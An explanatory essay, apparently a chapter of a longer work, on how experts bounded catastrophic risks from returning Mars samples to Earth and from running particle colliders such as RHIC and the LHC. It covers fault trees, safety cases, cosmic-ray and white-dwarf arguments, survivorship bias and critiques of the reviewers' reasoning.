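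In 2023 an ESA safety panel asked for an update of the 2012 study. The new review, finished in 2025, kept both sizes and the probability but expressed more reservations about the reasoning behind them. It called one in a million a "practical convention" and suggested that the public may have become less tolerant of such risks since the recent pandemics. It recommended research on what risks people would now accept and how much that depends on their trust in the institutions involved.

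The reviewers also wanted to rethink the size limit. An escaped microbe would probably travel on a grain of dust, so filtering it out depends more on the size and behaviour of the grain than on the size of the microbe. They recommended dropping the assumption that organisms from extreme environments don't make people ill, since some could harm patients with weak immune systems. They wanted the whole probability framework reconsidered immediately if a spacecraft confirmed signs of life on Mars before the samples reached Earth.

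The use of one in a million to limit different probabilities shows that the number is a convention. *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return* (2019) applied it to samples from Phobos, a moon of Mars that collects debris from impacts on the planet. There it limited the chance that a sample would contain any Martian microbes, rather than the chance that one would escape. The calculated probability was well below the limit, with 99% confidence even for a 30-gram sample.

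### Breaking the chain of contact

Engineers start by breaking the chain of contact, so that nothing exposed to Mars reaches the Earth or the Moon unless they have sterilised or sealed it. *The Planetary Protection Strategy of Mars Sample Return's Earth Return Orbiter Mission* (Cataldo, Affentranger and colleagues, 2023) describes how NASA and ESA planned to do this.

NASA's Perseverance rover has been sealing rock and soil in tubes since 2021. A lander would pack up to 30 tubes into a container, and a small rocket would launch the container into orbit around Mars. A European spacecraft would catch it there. A robotic arm would then move the container past lamps that would expose its outside to ultraviolet light at least three times as strong as the Sun's, and lock it inside a second vessel within the entry capsule. In a later version of the plan, the lander would keep the outside of the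 container clean, so that the chain of contact with Mars would be broken before the samples reached orbit.

The capsule would have no parachute or powered systems, because either could fail. It would hit a dry lakebed in Utah at about 145 km/h, and its structure would have to absorb the impact.

Cataldo and colleagues assumed that Martian dust would also cling to the outside of the European spacecraft, so it could not return to Earth. It would stay on a path that missed the Earth until about a week before arrival, then turn towards the planet, release the capsule and steer away into an orbit around the Sun that avoided the Earth for at least a century. The design had to ensure that no two independent faults or operator errors could prevent the spacecraft from steering away.

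### Three barriers and a shared fault

Engineers usually use a fault tree to estimate the probability of release from a design like this. They put the release at the top and work down through the failures that could lead to it. They multiply the probabilities when several barriers must all fail, and add them when any one of several faults would be enough. Adding is close to correct when the probabilities are small.

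Suppose three barriers stand between the Martian dust and the open air: an inner seal, an outer seal and the shell of the capsule. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or exactly one in a million. Three rather mediocre barriers meet the European limit.

Now suppose that one in every hundred failures of a barrier has a cause that also breaks the other two, such as a landing on rock instead of soft lakebed. That cause has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Adding the independent failures brings the probability of release to about 101 in a million, roughly a hundred times the limit. Better seals would barely help, because cutting each barrier's independent failures to a tenth would reduce that part of the risk from one in a million to one in a billion but leave the 100 in a million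 from the shared cause.

Much of the design therefore deals with things other than seals. The planners chose a landing area without roads, buildings or rough ground. They added a shield against micrometeoroids, which could puncture the heat protection and expose everything behind it. ESA planned a backup control centre away from the main one. Each measure removes a way for several safeguards to fail together, but only one that somebody has thought of. A fault tree leaves out the causes nobody imagined, which is one source of argument error, the chance that the reasoning behind the calculated figure is wrong.

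The calculations can still help planners compare designs. Analysts put the chance of breaking the planetary protection rules at 0.002% for one early mission concept and 1.3% for another. Both were above one in a million, by factors of 20 and 13,000, but a planner would have learned a lot from the difference.

Testing alone could never confirm that a capsule meets the limit, because by the rule of three that would take about three million landings without a leak. Engineers instead use a few physical tests to check computer models, and use the models to explore many more landings than they could stage. Sensitivity analysis helps them decide which tests to run. They vary the inputs to a model, such as landing speed or soil stiffness, and see which affect the result most. Borgonovo and Plischke, working with Cataldo and others, did this for the Mars capsule in *Global sensitivity analyses for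 test planning with black-box models* (2025). Detailed simulations took a lot of computing time, so they added many runs of a cruder model and used the detailed ones to check accuracy. Their method also allowed for inputs that vary together, which matters for the same reason as the shared fault in the example.

Choosing the right variable to test can matter more than running many tests, but the one-in-a-million figure still depends mostly on models of landings that nobody has observed.

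### A safety case instead of a single number

NASA's technical standard treats a release probability below one in a million for each phase of a mission as acceptable but doesn't require it. This is looser than ESA's limit on the whole century, since a mission with four phases could meet it with a total risk of nearly four in a million. Even so, NASA's Mars sample project decided that it could not apply a probability standard with high certainty to every phase. In *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance*, Clement (2025), who worked on the project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explains the approach it chose.

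It proposed standards that depended on the available evidence. For stray dust, where calculation was the only option, engineers would aim for a release probability of about one in a hundred million, to leave a wide margin for error. For the landing, they would select extreme but credible cases, with odds of around one in a million, and show by ordinary engineering methods that the containers would survive them. Where weight limits or a harsh environment ruled out both approaches, they would use the best available technology and explain the choice.

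All of this would go into a safety case, which NASA calls an assurance case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim would be that the return was safe enough for Earth's biosphere. Two narrower claims would support it, that the mission had broken the chain of contact at Mars and that the containers would hold through landing. The evidence for these claims would be the tests, the analyses and the data sent back during the flight.

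I'd trust this more than a bare figure, which can look precise even when its basis is weak. But it leaves much more to the reviewers' judgment, and a lot depends on who they are. NASA's rules call for independent review, and Clement expected another review by the executive branch of the US government, probably under a presidential directive. In December 2025, officials were still working out how that would happen.

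The project wanted final approval, with conditions attached, before the spacecraft left Mars orbit. After that, the spacecraft would be committed to one arrival at Earth, with two chances, a day and a half apart, to release the capsule. It would be travelling at about 12 kilometres a second, and there would be no time to convene a committee. If it failed to meet the conditions on the way, controllers would keep the capsule on board and leave the samples orbiting the Sun. Settling this in advance would avoid the kind of last-minute bargaining that preceded Apollo 11.

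Leaving a container with a doubtful seal in orbit around the Sun would work only because the cargo is rock. No agency is likely to do the same with astronauts. COSPAR insists that a crewed mission must not relax the goals of planetary protection and wants the crew quarantined, but it has published few details. NASA (2026) lists ways of breaking the chain of contact on crewed missions among the tools the agency has yet to develop.

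### What would let the samples out

The samples would go from the landing site to a high-containment laboratory, run much like those that handle dangerous infectious agents. Under COSPAR's rules, no portion may leave the laboratory until scientists have either tested it for life and biological hazards or sterilised it by a proven method. If they find something that replicates and does not come from Earth, the samples stay contained unless sterilised.

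This is a better condition for ending containment than the lunar quarantine had at first, because sterilisation lets scientists release samples without proving that they contain nothing hazardous. However, the heat or radiation that kills microbes may also damage the chemical traces researchers want to study, and a method proven on Earth's microbes might not work on something with a different chemistry. COSPAR recognises the second problem, warning that universal hazard tests and proven sterilisation may not be credible until scientists have examined the samples for evidence of life.

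A NASA and ESA team worked out what should count as a biological hazard, then proposed a new testing protocol in *Mars sample return campaign* (2026). Scientists also need to know what lifeless Martian rock looks like, or they could mistake odd chemistry for biology. NASA's *Planetary Protection Mars Sample Return and Curation Activities Publication Update* (2026) lists a related paper that makes this "abiotic background" a central component of the assessment.

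Microbes carried from Earth could cause the same mistake. If one reached Mars on the drill and returned in a sample tube, the tests might find life, and the samples could stay locked up needlessly. So the cleanliness rules for the outward journey also protect scientists' chance of getting the samples released. A false negative would be much worse for everyone else, because officials would approve the release of hazardous samples.

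### The meteorite objection

Critics think all this effort is unnecessary because Mars rocks already reach Earth without any containment. Asteroid impacts blast pieces off Mars, and some eventually fall here as meteorites. If Martian life were dangerous, the critics argue, the meteorites should already have brought it. The engineer Robert Zubrin, who founded the Mars Society to promote human settlement of Mars, has long been one of the best-known advocates of this argument.

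The planners of the sample return agree with much of this. Cataldo and colleagues note that some meteorites reach Earth quickly enough to avoid a sterilising dose of radiation. If Mars has life, they think it has very probably reached Earth without catastrophic effect. They add that a microbe that had never met an Earth animal would be unlikely to have evolved the means to infect one, and that most of our planet would be too hot and too wet for it. Their only reply is that the remaining risk is "not zero", which is a weak argument because the same is true of every risk.

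A stronger reply is that the meteorites are a poor match for the samples. Only tough rock survives being blasted off a planet, and nearly all the known Martian meteorites formed from molten rock. Perseverance has been collecting from an ancient river delta, because sediments laid down in water are a good place to look for traces of life. It has also collected loose soil and Martian air, which could never arrive as a meteorite. Its tubes would protect their contents from the vacuum of space and the heat of entry. The natural experiment may therefore have been repeated many times with the rocks least likely to carry life. Past harm would also be hard to recognize, because an extinction caused by a Martian microbe hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no sign of its cause.

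COSPAR accepts the meteorite argument for other places. For samples from comets, asteroids and icy moons, it asks six questions, including whether equivalent material already reaches Earth naturally. A clear "yes" to any of them is enough to avoid containment. Samples from Mars are restricted automatically, without these questions. That is defensible if the doubt is whether Martian meteorites are equivalent to the samples, but COSPAR would make a better case by asking the question about Mars and publishing the answer. I think the meteorites make a catastrophe much less likely, but we can't tell by how much because nobody knows whether any of them carried a living cell.

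### Who will bring the first samples home

The mission with the most developed plan is no longer going ahead. Its estimated cost had reached about $11 billion, and the samples were not due until 2040. The 2026 US spending agreement "does not support" the existing programme (quoted in Universe Today's *NASA's Mars Sample Return Is Dead, Paving The Way For China*). A new NASA team will start looking for alternatives in January 2027 and make recommendations by the end of that year (Smith 2026, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*). Among other things, it will consider whether it can remove some of the constraints on the mission. *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed* (David 2026) puts the team's final report in the winter of 2027–28.

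China will probably be the first country to bring samples back from Mars. Its Tianwen-3 mission is due to launch around 2028 and return around 2031. The Lunar Exploration and Space Engineering Center's *China's Mars Sample Return Mission*, a set of official slides, classes the mission as restricted Earth return and refers to a national standard and a design specification, but gives no limit on the probability of release. Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026) reports that a laboratory in Hefei will open, sterilise and test the samples, and that China has promised to follow COSPAR's policy. That policy sets no numerical limit on releases from restricted samples either. The first Martian samples to reach Earth may therefore arrive under rules without the one-in-a-million limit.

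Tianwen-3 is also meant to drill about two metres down, where radiation has done less damage to any traces of life (Deng 2026, *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces*). The European review considered Perseverance's samples unlikely to contain anything living because the rover cannot drill deep enough to reach shielded material, but it still ruled out relaxing the requirement for them. Two metres may not be deep enough to make much difference, but the reasoning about Perseverance's samples does not automatically apply to Tianwen-3's.

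The case for international inspection is that a leak of Mars samples in Hefei or Utah could affect every country, but only the government running the laboratory would have to be satisfied with the seals. At present COSPAR can only recommend that agencies share their plans before launch and report afterwards. No treaty gives foreign inspectors a right to enter a sample laboratory on Earth, although the Outer Space Treaty opens installations on the Moon to visitors from other states on a reciprocal basis.

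Some scientists would like to put the laboratory on the Moon. *Scientists Want to Build a Moon Quarantine to Stop Alien Germs* (Prada, 2026) describes a proposal to include a quarantine facility in NASA's plans for a permanent lunar base, though NASA has not adopted it. The distance from Earth would add a barrier that doesn't depend on seals. But COSPAR treats the Earth and the Moon as a single environment so that people can travel freely between them. Samples therefore need the same containment on the Moon as on Earth. A leak at the lunar facility would put the base's crew in quarantine, and people on Earth would have to decide whether to let them return.

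## Collider reviews: physical theory and the evidence of cosmic rays

The physicists who reviewed particle colliders had a better natural experiment than the Martian meteorites, because astronomers can measure the number and energy of the cosmic rays that strike planets and stars. They also had a well-tested theory of matter, whereas the Apollo biologists had no theory of lunar life. Between 1999 and 2008, the collider reviewers' main argument shifted from this theory to the evidence from stars.

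### Three feared events

A black hole forms when so much mass occupies so small a space that not even light can escape. Some feared that two colliding particles might make a microscopic black hole, which would settle inside the Earth and swallow it.

The second fear was that a collision might change the state of empty space. Physicists think of the vacuum as a medium that can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or ice. If our vacuum is not in the lowest-energy state, a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

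The third was the strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of two light kinds of quark, up and down. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter with a large share of a heavier kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, which is positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) described a possible result, a ball of strange matter with a radius of about 100 metres and roughly the mass of the Earth. If the conversion ran away, the planet would explode like a supernova. A positive strangelet would be harmless because it would gather electrons and sit in the surrounding material like any other atom.

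A dangerous strangelet needs four things to be true at once. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, set them out in 1999, with reasons for doubting each:

1. Strange matter must be stable in bulk without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star. Searches had found no stable strange matter anywhere.
2. Very small lumps must also last long enough to do harm, since a collision could not make large ones. Surface effects probably make small lumps fall apart.
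3. A collision between heavy nuclei must be able to produce such a lump. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so physicists compared this to making an ice cube in a furnace.
4. The most stable form must have a negative charge. Strange quarks are heavier than the other two kinds, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which would leave it positive.

If all four did hold, the reviewers knew of "no absolute barrier" to the strangelet's rapid growth.

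### Theory first at Brookhaven

John Marburger, the director of Brookhaven, commissioned the review before the laboratory started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei about 2 × 10¹¹ times over ten years. The reviewers, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, saw no reason to delay it, mainly on theoretical grounds.

They thought some of the alarm came from confusing total energy with concentrated energy. A well-hit baseball has far more energy than any particle collision, but that energy is spread over too much matter to do anything exotic. Other accelerators had already collided individual quarks at higher energies than RHIC would, but RHIC would be new in colliding hundreds of quarks in the same tiny volume.

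A black hole forms when 2GM/Rc² reaches 1, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass equivalent of the collision's energy, R the size of the region holding it, and c the speed of light. Using the largest M and smallest R they could justify, the reviewers reported a value of 10⁻²². Their inputs give about 3 × 10⁻³³, so the reported figure is tens of billions of times too high. The mistake is harmless because it exaggerates the danger, but it shows how easily argument error can get into even a one-line calculation by experts. A second measure, for quantum effects of gravity, was 10⁻³⁴. The reviewers called getting anywhere near 1 on that scale "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

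They also estimated how often RHIC might make a dangerous strangelet. In earlier experiments, each extra proton or neutron in a clump had cut the yield to about a fiftieth, and each strange quark might cut it to a fifth. A strangelet as heavy as 20 nucleons (protons or neutrons) with a charge of −1 needs 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a pair of nucleons stuck together, so the strangelet would need 18 more nucleons' worth of matter and 22 strange quarks:

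0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision

Over 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the estimated chance of making a strangelet is 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The reviewers considered this too high, because it ignores how hard it is to rearrange the clump into strange matter. But the estimate extends a pattern from ordinary nuclei through forty further steps, and it covers only one way of making a strangelet.

Direct experiments provided much less reassurance. Physicists had looked for strangelets at older accelerators and found none, but at best this ruled out production rates above about one in a billion collisions. At that rate, RHIC could still have made 200 strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that these searches could not show that RHIC was safe.

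### Counting collisions in the vacuum argument

Theory was least conclusive about vacuum decay. It suggested that triggering a decay would take far more concentrated energy than RHIC could supply, but the reviewers did not think it could provide an unequivocal bound, so they used a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees.

Hut and Rees counted cosmic-ray collisions in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. If any of those collisions had triggered a decay, the new vacuum would have reached us too. They found about 10⁴⁷ collisions between heavy nuclei at energies comparable to RHIC's. Dividing the planned collisions by the natural ones gives

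2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

as a bound on the chance that RHIC would destroy the vacuum. The rule of three would triple it, which hardly matters with numbers this small.

A much larger correction is needed because the 10⁴⁷ collisions were between iron nuclei, but RHIC would collide gold. Nuclei about as heavy as gold are about 10⁻⁵ times as common as iron in cosmic rays, and a collision needs two of them, so the number of natural collisions falls by a factor of 10¹⁰. That raises the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The review's introduction gives only the smaller bound; the correction for gold appears later. Either bound would be reassuring if the number of natural collisions were the only uncertainty.

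### Survivorship

The vacuum argument has a logical flaw that the reviewers did not discuss. Following Hut and Rees, they treated our existence as evidence that no natural collision had ever triggered a vacuum decay. But a decay leaves no survivors, so anyone able to look back would see a history without one, even if decays were common.

Astronomers can't check for vacuum decay by observing distant objects whose destruction would not have killed us, as they can for the other two dangers. The bubble it creates would expand at the speed of light and arrive together with the light from its edge, so nobody could see one destroy another galaxy and survive.

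*Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?* (2005), by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, avoids the problem by using the date of the Earth's formation as evidence, rather than its survival. Suppose catastrophes strike at random, on average once every 100 million years in any given place. A planet that produces observers a billion years earlier than another is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely to survive until they appear. Almost all observers would therefore live on planets that formed very early. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, later than many other rocky planets, which would be very unlikely if catastrophes were frequent.

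Tegmark and Bostrom used models of when planets form to conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen less than once per billion years. This limit can replace the flawed step in the vacuum calculation. If the 10⁴⁷ iron collisions were spread evenly over about 14 billion years, roughly 7 × 10⁴⁵ took place per billion years. At a rate of one catastrophe per 7 × 10⁴⁵ collisions, RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would have a chance of about 3 × 10⁻³⁵ of causing one, or 3 × 10⁻²⁵ after the correction for gold. Allowing for survivorship therefore weakens the bound by a factor of about 14, which is trivial compared with the margin.

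The repair works only if observers take about as long to appear on planets that formed early as on those that formed late, and if the models of planet formation are roughly right. It also applies only to disasters that nature can cause. If a collider did something cosmic rays never do, the Earth's late formation would not be evidence about the risk.

### The Moon and the supernovae

Strangelets would be slower and more local than vacuum decay, so the Brookhaven reviewers could look for their effects elsewhere, starting with the Moon. Cosmic rays that reach the Earth mostly hit light nuclei in the air, which are poor material for making strangelets. The Moon has no atmosphere, and its surface contains plenty of iron. Over five billion years, iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times at energies like those of Brookhaven's older accelerator. Since the Moon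 is still made of rock, none of those collisions produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there.

Most strangelets would break up before coming to rest. The reviewers therefore assumed that only one in a million would survive, which reduced the 10²⁸ collisions to an effective 10²². The bound on the risk from RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions was then 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The bound was weaker when calculated from natural collisions that more closely resembled RHIC's. At RHIC's energy, it was 10⁻⁵ for iron striking iron, but 1, which rules nothing out, for nuclei as heavy as gold striking iron.

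Jaffe and colleagues took the first figure most seriously because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was a good enough substitute for gold. Both expectations come from theory, so the bound depends on theory as well as observation. The Moon's survival is also subject to survivorship bias, because if the Moon had turned into strange matter quickly, releasing as much energy as Dar and colleagues estimated, everything on Earth would have died.

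The lunar argument also has a loophole that Dar and colleagues took more seriously. A collider's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary nucleus, and whatever it makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. If strangelets formed only at rest relative to the centre of the collision, every one formed on the Moon would be moving fast enough to break apart on impact, while those made at RHIC would survive.

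So they looked for natural collisions that resembled a collider's. Two cosmic rays of similar energy occasionally collide nearly head-on in space. Any slow strangelet produced this way would drift in the galaxy until a collapsing gas cloud swept it into a new star. It would then convert the star to strange matter, causing an explosion at least as bright as a supernova.

Dar and colleagues used p for the chance that one collision makes such a strangelet. Over ten billion years, collisions in space would leave 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre. A star like the Sun gathers its gas from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average. A galaxy has about 25 billion stars, so strangelets would destroy 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p of them a year. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, and they would have noticed if a new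 kind had raised that number by half. Strangelets can therefore destroy at most 0.0025 stars per galaxy a year, which means p is at most 10⁻¹⁹.

For RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. That is an odd way of putting it, because if p were at the bound, RHIC would produce an average of one planet-killing strangelet in that time. The Brookhaven reviewers declined to say what probability would be acceptable, and critics soon raised the omission.

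The supernova argument has a loophole too. A strangelet needs only about a ten-millionth of a second to leave a collider's detector and come to rest in the surrounding material, where it could start growing. One made in space would have to last for millions of years until a star formed around it. Strangelets that decayed after, say, a second could therefore still endanger the Earth without ever destroying a star.

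Each argument covers a case the other misses. Short-lived strangelets would still have had time to start growing on the Moon, and strangelets produced at rest would still have ended up in stars. Only strangelets that were both short-lived and always produced at rest could escape both. Jaffe and colleagues considered this combination highly contrived but conceded that observation alone gave "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They added that finding a way round a bound doesn't make the disaster more likely. That is correct, but ruling out the remaining case still required trusting the theory.

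### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The view that colliders could not realistically produce black holes lasted about two years. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) recounts how two teams of theorists showed in 2001 that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at CERN, might produce them. This would require space to have extra dimensions, too small to have been noticed, that make gravity much stronger over very short distances. Many physicists hoped to find them.

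CERN asked a group of scientists to reassess the danger. Their report, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), found "no basis for any conceivable threat", as quoted by Physics World. For black holes, the group relied on Hawking radiation, a process Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s, in which quantum effects make a black hole lose energy. Small black holes should lose energy fastest, and one from the LHC should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

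Nobody had observed this radiation. Within months, *Do black holes radiate?* (2003), a review in a physics journal, argued that theorists were unlikely to make a compelling case for or against it until they understood quantum gravity. It recommended taking seriously the possibility that miniature black holes don't evaporate. Johnson reports that a pioneer of the theory also questioned it in 2004.

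CERN commissioned another review. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, began by counting cosmic rays again. To match a 14 TeV collision between protons at the LHC (a TeV is a trillion electronvolts, a unit of energy), a cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least that much energy reach each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, and its age of 4.5 billion years is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Multiplying these together gives

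5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²² impacts

The LHC's two main detectors would each record about 10¹⁷ collisions over their working lives. Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of more than 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. They have produced the equivalent of about a billion on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, and about 10³¹ on all the stars in the visible universe together.

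The Earth's own record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the rule of three, 100,000 collider programmes' worth of natural collisions without a disaster give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the risk from the next programme, before any allowance for survivorship. Including the Sun and other stars makes the bound far smaller, but only if the natural collisions are comparable to the artificial ones.

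### Fast and slow black holes

Cosmic-ray collisions aren't a perfect match for those in a collider, for the reason Dar and colleagues gave in 1999. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at almost the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. In that case, billions of harmless fast black holes would be poor evidence that a slow one is safe.

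Giddings and Mangano did the detailed work on stable black holes for the CERN review in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (2008). They began by assuming that Hawking radiation does not exist. They also had to set aside the more general argument that anything colliding quarks can produce should be able to decay back into ordinary particles.

A black hole with an electric charge would lose energy as it passed through matter, as other charged particles do. The Earth would stop it if its mass were below about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both have survived for billions of years, so stable charged black holes must be harmless or impossible to make.

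That leaves neutral black holes, which would interact only through gravity. A fast one might scatter off about one particle on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun might not stop it. Physicists have trouble explaining how a black hole could lose its charge but not evaporate, because the two processes depend on similar quantum effects. Giddings and Mangano nevertheless assumed that this could happen.

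They then calculated how quickly a trapped black hole could grow inside the Earth, choosing the fastest rate wherever they were unsure. The rate depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop strengthening gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole would take billions of years to become dangerous, longer than the Sun will last. If it is greater, the black hole could consume the planet much sooner, perhaps in only tens of thousands of years if there are two fairly large extra dimensions.

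For the dangerous cases, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, the remains of burnt-out stars, which pack about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth and are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. Caution now required the opposite assumptions, so they assumed few black holes and slow growth. They even considered the case where every cosmic ray is an iron nucleus, which produces weaker collisions because its energy is divided among 56 nucleons. A suitable white dwarf would still collect more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years, and they would grow about 19,000 times faster there than in the Earth.

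The white dwarf also had to have a weak magnetic field, because a strong one drains energy from incoming cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano listed eight suitable stars, aged from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. The stars' survival rules out stable black holes if gravity stays unusually strong beyond about 1.5 nanometres. The Earth is safe anyway if that strength extends no further than about 20 nanometres, so the two arguments overlap.

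Neutron stars are even denser, and a black hole would consume one faster. But their magnetic fields are much stronger, so cosmic rays have trouble reaching the surface with enough energy. Giddings and Mangano proposed that some cosmic rays would instead hit a companion star and make a neutral black hole that would travel into the neutron star. Neutrinos from deep space could also make black holes on the neutron star's surface. Both routes depended on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that nobody had confirmed.

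The white-dwarf argument is much better than the original appeal to the Earth's survival. It avoids the survivorship problem, because we would still be here if most white dwarfs had disappeared. It also holds up against some mistakes in the physics, because the strong gravity that would let a black hole grow inside the Earth would also help a star to stop it. The remaining weakness is a possible error in the long chain of calculations about how black holes slow down and grow, processes that no astronomer has ever observed.

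The CERN review needed less new work on strangelets because RHIC had been running since 2000. The mixture of particles RHIC produced matched what a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees would emit, and strangelets should melt at that temperature. The LHC would be at least as hot, and its collisions would have a lower density of nucleons, so Ellis and colleagues expected it to make even fewer strangelets than RHIC. Experiments with copper nuclei at RHIC also supported using iron as a stand-in for gold in the lunar argument.

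These results were useful, but they came from running the machine whose safety had been in question. Ellis and colleagues planned a similar approach for the LHC, using the first thousand heavy-ion collisions as an initial test of the furnace model. The test made sense for a collider expected to repeat familiar physics, but it could not have protected anyone if one of those first collisions had been dangerous.

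### Plaga's objection

Shortly before the LHC started in 2008, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that Giddings and Mangano had overlooked black holes that radiate slowly enough to survive while absorbing matter from the Earth. They had considered only black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never radiate. The heat and radiation from a slowly radiating black hole could be catastrophic long before it had absorbed much of the planet.

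Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks that the scenario was inconsistent. They argued that Plaga had applied a radiation formula outside the conditions in which it was valid, and so had greatly overestimated the power. Plaga revised the paper but did not withdraw the concern, and Johnson notes that the reply addressed only some of Plaga's arguments. In 2009 Roberto Casadio, Sergio Fabi and Benjamin Harms examined the same kind of black hole, using a model that Casadio and Harms had helped develop and that Plaga had drawn on. They found that such a black hole could not grow catastrophically.

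The physics seems to favour Giddings and Mangano. Still, Plaga was right to look for a case between the two extremes, because ruling out danger at both ends of a range doesn't always rule it out in the middle. The strangelet arguments had failed for an intermediate case, in which strangelets decay too soon to reach a star but last long enough to threaten the Earth.

### Correction or bias?

Collider safety reviewers concluded in 1999, 2003 and 2008 that black holes posed no danger, but for a different reason each time. The 1999 reviewers argued that no machine could make black holes. The 2003 reviewers accepted that the LHC might make them, but argued that the black holes would evaporate. The 2008 reviewers argued that black holes would be harmless even if they didn't evaporate, because white dwarfs still exist.

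Johnson, a legal scholar, thinks this pattern could be evidence that the research was aimed at a particular result. He also quotes John Ellis, one of the 2008 reviewers, who told a magazine in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". The suspicion is reasonable because several reviewers had ties to the laboratories.

The quotation looks less damaging in full. Ellis was saying that the cosmic-ray argument had always answered each new worry, and he added that the community had a right to see CERN demonstrate it. Johnson also overstates one of the changes when he writes that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation. Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate, and added a second argument, based on stars, in case they didn't.

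The content of the 2008 work looks like a genuine correction to the previous review. Giddings and Mangano identified that review's weakest assumption, supposed it was false and looked for evidence that did not depend on it. If all the massive white dwarfs had turned out to be young or strongly magnetic, their argument would have had a gap that astronomers outside CERN could see. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* endorsed the result and described it as replacing plausible theory with observation.

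The bias shows in how sure the reviewers said they were. The 2003 group said that no threat was even conceivable, but if the 2008 calculations were necessary, that claim was too strong. The 2003 conclusion rested on a process nobody had observed, yet it was worded as strongly as the 2008 conclusion, which had far better evidence behind it. A reader who saw only the conclusions could not have told that the evidence had improved. None of the reviewers said in advance what finding would have led them to recommend against switching on the collider.

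They could also be slow to respond to criticism. Three years after Tegmark and Bostrom had explained the survivorship problem, Ellis and colleagues still argued that the continued existence of the universe showed that collisions could not trigger vacuum decay. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee agreed, and added that a bubble of new vacuum would have had visible effects even in distant galaxies. It did not address the problem that such a bubble would travel as fast as its own light, so no one could see it before it arrived. Neither panel corrected for survivorship, but their conclusion was almost certainly right, since the corrected bound is still minute.

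### More collisions and higher energies

Reviews can also go out of date when a laboratory upgrades its machine. In 2014 Brookhaven was preparing to increase RHIC's collisions to about 20 times the original design level. Gizmodo pointed out that the first risk assessment had not considered this increase. Zyga (2014), in *What are the chances that a particle collider's strangelets will destroy the Earth?*, reported that critics were calling for a new investigation, however small the risk. Twenty times as many collisions would raise the supernova-based bound from one in 50 million to one in 2.5 million.

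From 2010, RHIC also ran at reduced energies. The 1999 reviewers had argued that strangelets, if they existed, would form more easily at lower energies. Older accelerators had already covered much of that range, but they fired a beam at a stationary target, so the products flew off fast, and a slow strangelet from a low-energy collider was a new case. The theoretical objections to dangerous strangelets still applied, and a short supplement to the review would probably have been enough to cover it.

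CERN's upgrade of the LHC, due to start around 2030, should eventually produce about ten times as many collisions as the original programme, at no more than the 14 TeV already reviewed. Cosmic rays striking the Earth have therefore already produced the equivalent of over 10,000 upgraded programmes, compared with over 100,000 of the original. The increase barely affects the white-dwarf argument, which shows that dangerous black holes of this kind don't form at these energies. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* cites the 2008 review to reassure the public.

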